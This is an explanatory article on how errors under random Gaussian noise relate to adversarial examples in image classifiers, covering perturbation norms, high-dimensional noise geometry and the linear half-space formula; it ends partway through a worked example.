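# Input dimension, errors in noise and adversarial robustness

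## What are errors in noise and adversarial examples, and why compare them?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose weights come from training on labelled pictures. The best are close to perfect on clean test pictures, but they make mistakes on altered pictures that people find easy. Some of those mistakes come from random noise, which shifts every pixel value by a random amount, much as a camera sensor does in poor light. Others come from adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has changed very slightly to make the classifier get them wrong.

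Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and found that these caused far more errors than random noise of about the same size. They used MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. One of their networks mislabelled 2% of the test digits. Random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 per pixel raised that to 2.2%. They then searched, digit by digit, for the smallest change that would fool the network. Those changes had almost the same average size, 0.062, but raised the error rate to 100%. In another test, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right.

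So a classifier can still be right after a large random change to its input and wrong after a tiny chosen one. The 2.2% and the 100% came from changes of about the same size, so the difference must come from the direction of the change.

### The error set, and two ways to measure it

A picture made of n numbers is a point in a space of n dimensions. For an MNIST digit, n is 784. CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, has 32 by 32 colour pictures with three values per pixel, so n is 3,072. A classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, and the surfaces between the regions are its decision boundaries. The points it labels incorrectly make up the error set, E.

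Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define both kinds of robustness through E. Take a picture x₀ that the classifier gets right, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n values. The noise error rate is the probability of landing in the error set:

μ = P(x₀ + σz ∈ E), where z is a list of n independent standard normal values.

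Noise accuracy is the share of noisy pictures that escape E. Estimating it is easy: make many noisy copies and count the mistakes.

The other quantity is the distance to the nearest error, d(x₀, E). An attacker who may change the picture by at most ε can succeed exactly when this distance is no more than ε. Ford and colleagues point out that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard for each test picture. Researchers therefore attack the classifier and report its robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that stay correctly classified under the strongest attack they tried. This figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might find more errors.

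*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench classifies 93.6% of clean pictures correctly, and 75.28% under attack. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods, which here can change each pixel value by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255 (an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255).

Noise accuracy measures how much of a region E fills, while robust accuracy depends on whether E enters a small ball around the picture at all. One can be high while the other is low. If E reaches towards x₀ only as a needle so thin that one noisy copy in a billion lands in it, noise accuracy at x₀ is almost perfect, but an attacker who finds the needle still succeeds. If E instead contains everything beyond some distance r from x₀ and nothing closer, every attack with a limit below r fails, but noise strong enough to carry the picture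 past r always produces an error. Neither accuracy therefore determines the other in general, and any link between them must come from the shape that E actually has in trained classifiers.

Some papers call a version of noise accuracy "probabilistic robustness". *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that the prediction stays correct when the picture is changed at random within a ball of fixed radius around it. The Gaussian noise in Ford and colleagues' work has no such limit, and it typically moves a picture much farther than an attack does.

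### Does the altered picture keep its label?

All of this assumes that the altered picture has the same right answer as the original. Ford and colleagues make this assumption outright, as do most researchers who study image corruption. Without it, there would be no way to score answers on the noisy copies, because nobody has labelled them.

For photographs the assumption is reasonable up to quite strong noise. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, had 15 people sort distorted photographs of dogs into ten breeds. In preliminary tests people still did well at a noise level of 100 on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.4 where pixels run from 0 to 1. In the main experiment they beat three neural networks on noisy pictures, including networks with extra training on noise. Ford and colleagues trained several of their models on noise of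 up to 0.4. The assumption is less safe for tiny pictures, because the eye has fewer pixels to average over. Szegedy and colleagues' classifier failed on half of the hardly readable digits, but those digits may not all have still had a right answer.

Even attacks within the usual size limits can change the true label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures on which their best model failed under AutoAttack. They showed the attacked versions to three people and the language model GPT-4, and counted a picture as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. Of the 727 invalid pictures, some no longer showed anything recognisable, and others showed a clear object of the wrong class. Removing these 727 pictures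 raised the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The panel had only three people, all from the research team, so the exact count is weak evidence. The direction of the result is still plausible, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. If that is right, the assumption is weakest for the most robust models, because some of their remaining "errors" are pictures whose class really has changed.

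### Three definitions of an adversarial example

When changing an input can also change its true label, the definition of a successful attack matters. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use into three types. Here f is the classifier, c is the true label, x is the original input and x′ is the changed one.

- **Changed prediction:** f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier's answer differs from its earlier answer, right or wrong.
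- **Corrupted instance:** f(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the true label of the original.
- **Error region:** f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is wrong for the changed input itself, so x′ lies in E.

Diochnos and colleagues show on a toy problem how much these can differ. The input is a row of switches, each on or off at random. The true answer is "yes" when all the switches in a certain group are on, and the classifier has learned the same kind of rule but for the wrong group. Suppose the true group is switches 1 to 5, but the classifier uses switches 1 to 20. It is then wrong only when the first five are on and at least one of the other fifteen is off, which happens about 3% of the time.

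To change the prediction, which is nearly always "no", an attacker has to turn on every switch among the twenty that is off. That takes ten flips on average. For a corrupted instance, the average is a little under ten. Reaching the error region only requires turning on the first five switches, which takes two and a half flips on average. The prediction is still "no", but it is now wrong because the true answer has changed. The classifier therefore looks about four times as robust by the first two definitions as it does by the third.

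The definitions differ most for a perfect classifier. E is empty, so the distance to the nearest error is infinite and no attack can succeed under the error-region definition. Under the other two definitions, the same classifier can still seem fragile. When an input near the true border between two classes is pushed across it, a perfect classifier correctly changes its answer, but both definitions count that change as a successful attack.

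The definition a theorem uses affects how to read it. A proof that derives nearby errors from a nonzero error rate uses the error-region definition and doesn't apply to a perfect classifier. A proof that even perfect classifiers are vulnerable must use one of the other definitions, and the "attack" may then have simply changed what the picture shows.

Experiments mostly avoid this issue. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that the error-region definition is usually impossible to measure, because changed inputs come without labels, and uses the corrupted-instance definition instead. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, explain that this choice matters little in practice, because the three definitions nearly agree if the classifier is accurate and small changes almost never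 alter the true label. In experiments on noisy or attacked pictures, "the error set" therefore means the inputs whose predicted label differs from the label of the clean original.

### One attack and two ways of training

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Its usual form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker starts at a random point within the size limit and computes the gradient of the model's loss (a score of how wrong the answer is) with respect to every pixel value. Each value then moves a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss. If the result has left the allowed region, the attacker projects it back to the nearest allowed point, and the cycle repeats:

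xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))), where Π is the projection.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. It isn't proof, though. Any error PGD finds is real, but PGD can fail to find one that exists.

At each step of adversarial training, the trainer runs the PGD attack on the current batch of pictures, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. This is a min-max problem, in which the trainer seeks weights that minimise the highest loss an allowed change can cause. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks, which was a record in 2017. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with the common ten-step attack takes nine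 times the usual computation.

Training on noise doesn't require an adversarial attack. Ford and colleagues picked a noise level at random between zero and a fixed maximum, added Gaussian noise of that strength to the training image, and kept the original label. They call this Gaussian data augmentation. The same method works with other noise distributions, and Zhang and colleagues include uniform and Laplace noise in their benchmark.

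### Two research lines and the claim that joins them

Research on attacks grew out of computer security. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a linear filter while leaving it readable. Biggio and Roli object to the many later papers that date the field from Szegedy and colleagues' work on deep networks. But that work did establish the standard problem, in which an opponent searches for the worst-case small change to an image.

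Researchers who studied corrupted images measured average performance under conditions such as dim light, motion blur and lossy compression, rather than performance against an attacker. Dodge and Karam's dog experiment is one example. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced a shared benchmark for this work called ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each to photographs from the large ImageNet collection. They deliberately distinguished their average-case measure from the worst-case one, and remarked that many papers used "robustness" to mean only adversarial robustness.

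By 2019 people were asking how the two were related, for example in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019). But the separation has lasted, and as late as 2025 Zhang and colleagues presented their benchmark of training methods for probabilistic robustness as the first.

Ford and colleagues argue that errors in noise and adversarial examples are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". On this view, both come from the same set of inputs that the model misclassifies. Random noise samples the bulk of that set, and an adversarial attack finds the point in it nearest to the original input.

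Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that adversarial examples form a set of extremely low probability that is nonetheless dense, like the rational numbers on a line, so that one lies close to almost every picture. They did not know how common such points were. Ford and colleagues argue that E needs no such structure for errors to lie close to pictures. If the boundary near a picture were flat, the noise level σ and the error rate μ would fix the distance to the nearest error, and for realistic values that distance is short compared with the length of the noise. This is because noise spreads its length over all n dimensions, and only the part pointing straight at the boundary brings the picture closer to an error. With thousands of dimensions, that part is a small fraction of the noise's length.

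If they are right, a method that moves the nearest errors farther away should also reduce errors in noise, and vice versa. In the ICML 2019 proceedings version, which lists Gilmer first, they therefore recommend measuring test error in noisy images, which anyone proposing a defence should have enough computing power to do.

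## How is the size of a perturbation measured when inputs have thousands of dimensions?

A perturbation δ is a list of n changes, one for each number in the input. To call it large or small, researchers have to boil the list down to one figure, and they have several ways of doing so. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, define most of them with a single formula:

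‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

Four members of this ℓp family matter here:

- **ℓ0** is the number of values that change at all.
- **ℓ1** is the sum of the absolute changes.
- **ℓ2** is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- **ℓ∞** is the largest change to any one value.

The formula gives ℓ1 and ℓ2 directly and approaches ℓ∞ as p grows. ℓ0 is defined separately as the number of places where the two inputs differ, which is also called the Hamming distance. It isn't a true norm, since doubling every change leaves it the same instead of doubling it. The number of switches flipped in Diochnos and colleagues' toy problem was a Hamming distance. For colour pictures, some papers count changed pixels instead of changed values, and recolouring one pixel can change three values.

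Mean squared error is the squared ℓ2 length divided by n, or ‖δ‖₂²/n. It is the average squared change per value, so its square root gives the typical change to one value.

Two perturbations of a CIFAR-10 picture (n = 3,072, values from 0 to 1) show how far these measures can disagree:

| Measure | Every value changes by 0.01 | One value changes by 0.554 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 3,072 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | 30.7 | 0.554 |
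| ℓ2 | 0.554 | 0.554 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.01 | 0.554 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

In an input with about 3,000 dimensions, a change to a single coordinate can have the same ℓ2 length, and so the same mean squared error, as a change spread evenly over all the coordinates. The single change is then 55 times larger by ℓ∞ and 55 times smaller by ℓ1, where 55 is roughly √n for n dimensions. In general, the ℓ2 length lies between the ℓ∞ size and √n times the ℓ∞ size, so the range of possible ℓ2 lengths for a given ℓ∞ size widens as n grows.

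The small change that raises the loss most also depends on the norm, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. With an ℓ2 limit, the best change points along the gradient. With an ℓ∞ limit, it moves every input value by the maximum amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. With an ℓ1 limit, it changes only the value where the gradient is steepest.

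### How long is Gaussian noise, and which way does it point?

In Gaussian noise of level σ, the squared change to each of the n input values averages σ², so the squared length of the noise averages nσ², and its length is close to σ√n. The standard deviation of this length is only about 0.7σ, however large n is. At σ = 0.1 and n = 3,072, nearly all noisy copies therefore lie at a distance of between 5.3 and 5.8 from the original picture.

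Gaussian noise concentrates in a thin shell away from the centre because there is hardly any volume near the centre, even though the density is highest there. The course notes *Gaussian Annulus Theorem* explain that the density falls with distance from the centre while the available volume grows very fast, and the two balance in the shell. For σ = 1, the theorem states that the length of the noise differs from √n by more than β with probability at most 3exp(−cβ²), where c is a fixed constant.

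The direction of the noise matters even more. Along any fixed direction, such as the one to the nearest error, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, whatever n is. The whole noise vector has length σ√n, so its component in that direction is typically 1/√n of its length. In three dimensions, a random direction is more than 30 degrees from perpendicular to the fixed one half the time, while in 3,072 dimensions it is typically one degree from perpendicular. Lecture notes by Fularczyk give the corresponding result for a solid ball in high dimensions, where most of the volume lies close to the equator whichever point is chosen as the north pole.

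The table compares noise at σ = 0.1 with the longest perturbation that an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows. That perturbation changes every value by 8/255, so its length is (8/255)√n.

| Input | n | Length of noise at σ = 0.1 | Largest ℓ2 length under ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | Typical tilt of noise from a right angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 2.80 | 0.88 | 2.0° |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 5.54 | 1.74 | 1.0° |
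| 224 by 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 38.8 | 12.2 | 0.15° |

The noise is always about 3.2 times as long as the attack. But in a direction that involves all the values equally, the attack can move the CIFAR-10 picture by 1.74 and the photograph by 12.2, while the noise typically moves either image by 0.1. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, this difference arises because the many small changes in random noise mostly cancel one another, while an attacker picks the signs of the changes so that they add up.

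### What happens when the picture gets bigger?

Under the same ℓ2 limit, an evenly spread perturbation changes each value less in a larger picture. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, shifts each value by about 2.3 steps on the 0–255 scale. Spread over the photograph in the table, it shifts each value by a third of one step, which would disappear if the picture were saved in the usual format. Shafahi and colleagues also point out that two pictures with n values from 0 to 1 can be up to √n apart in ℓ2 and up to n apart in ℓ1. In ℓ∞ they can be at most 1 apart.

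Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore scale the limit with the dimension:

εp = ε∞ · n^(1/p)

For ℓ2, the limit then grows with √n. This keeps the typical change per value constant. It also preserves the signal-to-noise ratio (the length of the picture divided by the length of the perturbation), because the length of a natural picture grows roughly as √n. They chose that ratio because they think the eye responds to it, though they acknowledge that the eye's sensitivity also depends on how fine the pattern is.

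Copying pixels makes the effect of scale easy to follow. Shafahi and colleagues enlarge MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. Take b = 2, so that a 28 by 28 digit becomes 56 by 56 and n rises from 784 to 3,136. Now enlarge a perturbation that changes every pixel by 0.05 in the same way:

| Measure | 28 by 28 | 56 by 56 | Grows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 39.2 | 156.8 | b² |
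| ℓ2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | b |
| ℓ∞ | 0.05 | 0.05 | no change |
| Mean squared error | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | no change |

Doubling the width and height of a digit image doubles its ℓ2 length, even though the picture is otherwise unchanged. Shafahi and colleagues prove that the best achievable robustness also doubles. If every possible classifier of the original digits has errors within ε of at least a given share of the images, then every classifier of digits enlarged by a factor of b per side has errors within bε of at least the same share. The converse also holds.

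An attack on a small digit becomes an attack on the large one when the attacker copies each of its pixels across the corresponding block, which multiplies its length by b. Conversely, any classifier of small digits can classify large ones if each block is first averaged down to one pixel. Averaging shrinks the length of any perturbation by a factor of at least b, so an attack of length bε on the large digit becomes one of length at most ε on the small digit. The large classifier is therefore at least as robust as the small one once its distances are divided by b.

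Whether inputs are more vulnerable in higher dimension can therefore depend on the measure. Suppose the shortest successful attack on a digit has an ℓ2 length of 1.5 at the small size and 2 at the large size. The larger digit is harder to attack by ℓ2 length but easier by mean squared error, which falls from 0.0029 to 0.0013.

In real results too, the choice of measure can change whether robustness appears to rise or fall with input size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large photographs to several sizes and reported the mean squared error needed to fool a classifier on 90% of them. For their most robust food classifier, that error falls from 0.000316 at 64 by 64 to 0.0000568 at 400 by 400, but the equivalent ℓ2 length rises from about 2.0 to 5.2. Mean squared error is the fairer measure of how much each pixel has to change, but a reader has to convert it before comparing their finding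 with a theorem about ℓ2 length.

### Distance from which input, and through which space?

Results that use the same norm can still differ in where they measure distance from. The distance d(x₀, E) starts at the clean picture. Ford and colleagues also use the median distance from a noisy copy of the picture to the nearest error, and the theorem that holds for any classifier is about this second distance. The two distances are equal for a flat boundary but can differ greatly for other shapes. For example, suppose E were everything more than 5.7 from a CIFAR-10 picture. At σ = 0.1, roughly 1% of noisy copies would land in E. A typical noisy copy would be about 0.16 from an error, while the clean picture would be 5.7 away.

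Results also differ in how they summarize many inputs. Each input has its own nearest error, and a paper may report the median of these distances, the smallest of them, or the share below some limit. If one picture in a thousand lies 0.01 from an error and the rest lie 2 away, the minimum is 0.01 and the median is 2. One theorem by Shafahi and colleagues gives the probability that a random input has an adversarial example within ε. Another has tighter bounds but guarantees only that some input in the class has one, which is a much weaker reason to worry about a classifier.

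Finally, the attacker may or may not have to stay among realistic pictures. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make this precise with a generative model g, a function that turns a list of random numbers z (the latent vector) into a picture g(z). They define two distances for a picture x = g(z):

- **In-distribution distance, r_in:** the distance from x to the nearest picture that g can produce and that the classifier labels differently.
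- **Unconstrained distance, r_unc:** the distance from x to the nearest point of any kind that the classifier labels differently.

The unconstrained attacker has more points to choose from, so r_unc is never larger than r_in. For an ordinary classifier, r_unc could be far smaller, but Fawzi and colleagues show how to modify any classifier so that r_unc is at least half of r_in. The modified classifier takes an input, finds the nearest picture that g can produce, and returns the original classifier's label for that picture.

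Suppose a change of length r to x alters the modified classifier's answer. Since x is a picture g can produce, the nearest such picture to the changed input is at most r away from it. That picture is therefore at most 2r from x, and the original classifier labels it differently from x, so r_in is at most 2r. In practice the method needs a good generative model and a search for the nearest picture, but the result means that limits proved for all classifiers are much the same for both distances.

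Fawzi and colleagues also measure distance in the latent space, as the size of the smallest change to the latent vector z that alters the label. Such a change can affect the lighting or the features of an object. This distance can't be compared with a distance in pixels unless one knows how much the generator g stretches or shrinks distances, and the dimension of z usually differs from n.

### Do these distances match what people see?

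The size of a perturbation is measured with Lp-norms, which do not capture visual similarity very well. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) questioned their use for this purpose in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, and Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested the whole family of p-norms in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* They showed people photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and each participant pressed a key to strengthen a change until it was just noticeable. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

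People do not judge changes to a photograph by any ℓp norm with p above zero. If they did, all the just-noticeable changes to one photograph would have the same size in that norm. Two of the changes tested each altered 288 red values by a uniform amount, so their norms were equal whenever that amount was the same. On the cat photograph, people noticed the change at a median of 62 steps when the altered values were scattered at random, but at 37 steps when they were around the eyes. The study used only three photographs, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute a rule meant to hold for all photographs.

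Perceptual measures try to do better by comparing patterns instead of separate values. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two pictures x and y in small windows. With m for the mean of a window, s for its standard deviation and s_xy for the covariance, it multiplies three terms:

SSIM = [(2m_x m_y + C₁)/(m_x² + m_y² + C₁)] · [(2s_x s_y + C₂)/(s_x² + s_y² + C₂)] · [(s_xy + C₃)/(s_x s_y + C₃)]

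The terms compare brightness, contrast and local structure, and the small constants C keep the fractions stable. Identical pictures score 1. LPIPS passes both pictures through a trained neural network and compares the internal activations, using weights fitted to human judgements. A lower LPIPS score means greater similarity.

These scores add information that the norm leaves out. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports an average SSIM of 0.85 for attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports 0.892 for its own attacks at 8/255, so the same limit does not always mean the same distortion. Those attacks had an average LPIPS score of 0.067, close to the 0.074 from cropping two pixels and resizing. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the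 right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight shift or rotation is almost invisible but can be very large in an ℓp norm.

Still, a better score does not prove that people see less. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) treats LPIPS as a separate measurement and draws no conclusion from it about visibility. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, SSIM and distances inside a neural network also failed to match people's judgements. The rarely used ℓ3 norm fit those judgements best of all the measures they tried.

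Norms persist partly out of habit. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found 27 that used pixel norms, about half of them because earlier papers had. There are also practical reasons. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) criticise norms because noise, blur and a real change of class can all have the same ℓ∞ size. But they still call norms a natural starting point, because a norm works for any task, is easy to compute, and gives a region onto which an attack such as PGD can easily project.

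*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the norm limit with a limit on LPIPS, a learned measure of how similar two images look. However, *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that imperceptible changes can often reverse which of two images such a measure rates as closer to a third. A defence tested with a learned measure therefore depends on a second network that an attacker can also fool.

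ℓ2 length also has an advantage for comparing attacks with Gaussian noise, because it treats all directions alike and the noise is equally likely to point in any direction.

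## For a linear classifier, what does error in noise say about the nearest error?

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and picks one of two labels by the sign of the total. For such a classifier, the error rate in noise exactly determines the ℓ2 distance to the nearest error, so finding that distance doesn't require running an attack.

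### Deriving the half-space formula

A linear classifier gives a picture x the score w·x + b, where w is a list of n weights and b is a constant. Suppose it gets a picture x₀ right with a positive score s₀, and assume as before that altered copies of x₀ keep the same right answer. The error set E is then the half-space on the far side of the flat surface where the score is zero.

1. A change δ alters the score by w·δ. Among all changes of a given length, the one that lowers the score most points directly against w, and it lowers the score by ‖w‖₂ times its length. The shortest change that brings the score to zero therefore has length d = s₀/‖w‖₂.
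2. Gaussian noise σz alters the score by σ(w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ). A sum of independent Gaussian values is also Gaussian, and the variances add, so this change has mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂.
3. The classifier makes an error when the noise lowers the score by more than s₀. That is a drop of s₀/(σ‖w‖₂), or d/σ, standard deviations. So μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below t.
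4. Inverting Φ gives the half-space formula:

d(x₀, E) = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

The minus sign makes the distance positive, since Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative whenever μ is below one half. The formula doesn't include the weights, so someone can work out the distance just by feeding noisy copies of the input to the classifier and counting the mistakes.

Ford and colleagues give the example of σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01. One percent of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. The error count doesn't have to be very precise. Out of 1,000 noisy copies one would expect 10 errors, and a count of 5 or 18 would only move the estimate to 0.26 or 0.21.

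The table gives the distance to the nearest error for other error rates at σ = 0.1. The last column compares this distance with the length of the noise on a CIFAR-10 image, about 5.54.

| Noise error rate μ | Distance to the nearest error | Noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

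The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as the error rate falls. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a billion only increases the distance from 0.23 to 0.60. For the nearest error to be 5.54 away, as far as a typical noisy copy, the error rate would have to be around 10⁻⁶⁶⁹. A linear classifier can therefore make almost no errors in noise and still have errors much closer than the noisy copies it classifies correctly.

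With more than two labels, the formula gives a range for the distance to the nearest error. A linear classifier with ten labels has up to nine flat boundaries around a picture, one for each wrong label, and E is the union of the half-spaces beyond them. The error rate in noise is at least what the nearest boundary alone would cause, and at most nine times that. At σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, the nearest error is between 0.23 and 0.31 away. This range is narrow for the same reason that the distances in the table change so little.

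### Where the dimension comes in

The input dimension n does not appear in the formula, so at σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01 the nearest error is 0.23 away whether n is 3 or 3,072. The typical length of the noise, σ√n, does grow with n. At n = 3, a typical noisy copy is 0.17 from the original, so the nearest error is farther away than most noisy copies. At n = 3,072, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far as the nearest error.

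In general, the noise is √n/|Φ⁻¹(μ)| times as long as the shortest successful attack. Researchers knew about the √n factor well before 2019. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2015) found that linear classifiers withstand random noise better than adversarial changes by a factor proportional to √n. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) gave bounds with explicit constants and extended them to decision boundaries that curve only slightly.

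Their 2016 set-up measures how far a picture must move along a random direction, forwards or backwards, before its label changes, so it doesn't involve a noise level. If the direction makes an angle θ with w, that distance is d/|cos θ|. Since |cos θ| is typically about 1/√n, the distance is typically about √n times d. The constants are loose for a single direction, because it can run almost parallel to the boundary. For half of all directions, the distance is less than about 1.5√n times d.

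There are two correct ways to read this result. Fawzi and colleagues call it a "blessing of dimensionality", since a classifier can tolerate large random noise even when a picture lies very close to the boundary. Ford and colleagues reason in the other direction, and infer that d is small from the errors a classifier makes in noise.

The 2016 paper also covers an attacker who can combine only k randomly chosen directions. The part of w in the span of those directions is about √(k/n) of its full length, so the shortest successful attack is about √(n/k) times d. This estimate is quite accurate for k above 250 or so. If k is 1% of n, which is about 31 of the 3,072 directions for a CIFAR-10 picture, the attack needs to be only ten times as long as the shortest unrestricted attack. In the running example, an attacker with 31 random directions would need a change of length about 2.3, which is still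 less than half the length of the noise.

### Attacks in other norms, and other kinds of noise

The formula gives an ℓ2 distance. Under an ℓ∞ limit ε, the attacker moves every value by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁. The ℓ∞ distance to the nearest error is therefore s₀/‖w‖₁, or

d∞ = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) · ‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁

The distance now depends on the weights and on n. If all 3,072 weights have the same size, ‖w‖₁ is √n times ‖w‖₂, and the nearest error in the running example is 0.0042 away, or about one step on the 0–255 scale. If the classifier uses only one input value, the two norms are equal and the distance is 0.23, or 59 steps. The noise error rate is 1% in both cases.

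Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, worked this out for every norm with p of at least 1. They draw noise uniformly from an ℓp ball and scale it up until it changes the label with some chosen small probability. They then compare that size with the smallest successful attack in the same norm. Up to constants that depend only on the chosen probability, the ratio is

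n^(1/p) · ‖w‖q/‖w‖₂, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For n = 3,072 this factor comes to:

| Weights of the classifier | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same size | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Pointing in a random direction | 44 | 55 | 222 |
| Only one weight not zero | 1 | 55 | 3,072 |

The ℓ2 column is √n whatever the weights are. When only one input value affects the output, an ℓ∞ attacker gains nothing over random noise, because the noise also moves that value by up to the full limit. An ℓ1 attacker gains the most from this same classifier, because the attack can put the whole allowed change into that one value, while random noise spreads it over all 3,072. Franceschi and colleagues prove that for weights in a random direction the factor is close to a constant times √n for every p above 1, and close to √(2n ln n) for p = 1. So √n is a fair rule of thumb, but for any norm except ℓ2 it depends on an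 assumption about the weights.

They also allow Gaussian noise in which the values vary by different amounts or vary together. The half-space formula then holds if σ stands for the standard deviation of the noise in the direction of w. Suppose the noise makes a whole CIFAR-10 picture brighter or darker by adding the same random amount, with standard deviation 0.1, to every value. For a classifier with equal weights, an error rate of 1% then puts the nearest error at 12.9, compared with 0.23 for independent noise of the same standard deviation. If the weights sum to zero, this brightness noise never changes the score, so the error rate is zero whatever the distance d to the nearest error. Independent noise with the same standard deviation on every value avoids this problem, because it varies equally in every direction.

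### Do many small changes add up to a large one?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the sum ε‖w‖₁ to explain why adversarial examples exist. Researchers had guessed that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, but the paper argued that a linear model in high dimension is enough. If the weights have average size a, an attack with ℓ∞ limit ε shifts the score by εan. The shift grows in proportion to n, although no single value moves by more than ε. With enough dimensions, they argue, changes too small for an 8-bit image file to record can add up to a large change in the score.

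The effects of random noise on different pixels mostly cancel. If a classifier reads digits with 784 pixels and its weights all have size a, moving every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction shifts the score by 196a, while moving each pixel up or down by 0.25 at random typically shifts it by only 7a.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on a linear classifier (logistic regression) trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% at ε = 0.25. That is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the changes are easy to see. The experiment confirms that linear models have nearby errors, but it used only one image size, so it did not test the claim about n.

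Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that although the attack's effect w·δ grows in proportion to n, so does the score w·x that it has to overcome, provided that the weights and pixels keep the same typical sizes. The ratio of the effect to the score then stays constant.

They checked this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies n by 51, and adding a little noise to both sets. A linear support vector machine (another standard linear classifier) had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. The perturbation needed to fool it on 99% of the digits had an ℓ2 length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, but the typical change per pixel was almost the same, at 0.164 and 0.155.

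This is strong evidence against the claim that dimension alone causes the problem. But enlarging a picture adds pixels that nearly repeat their neighbours, and n can grow in other ways. Much depends on what the new pixels contain, as a small example shows. Pixels in one class average 0.04 above a middle grey and pixels in the other average 0.04 below it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. The best classifier adds up all the pixels and checks the sign. The table compares three ways of going from 784 independent pixels to 78,400. Its distances and noise error rates are for the average picture of a class.

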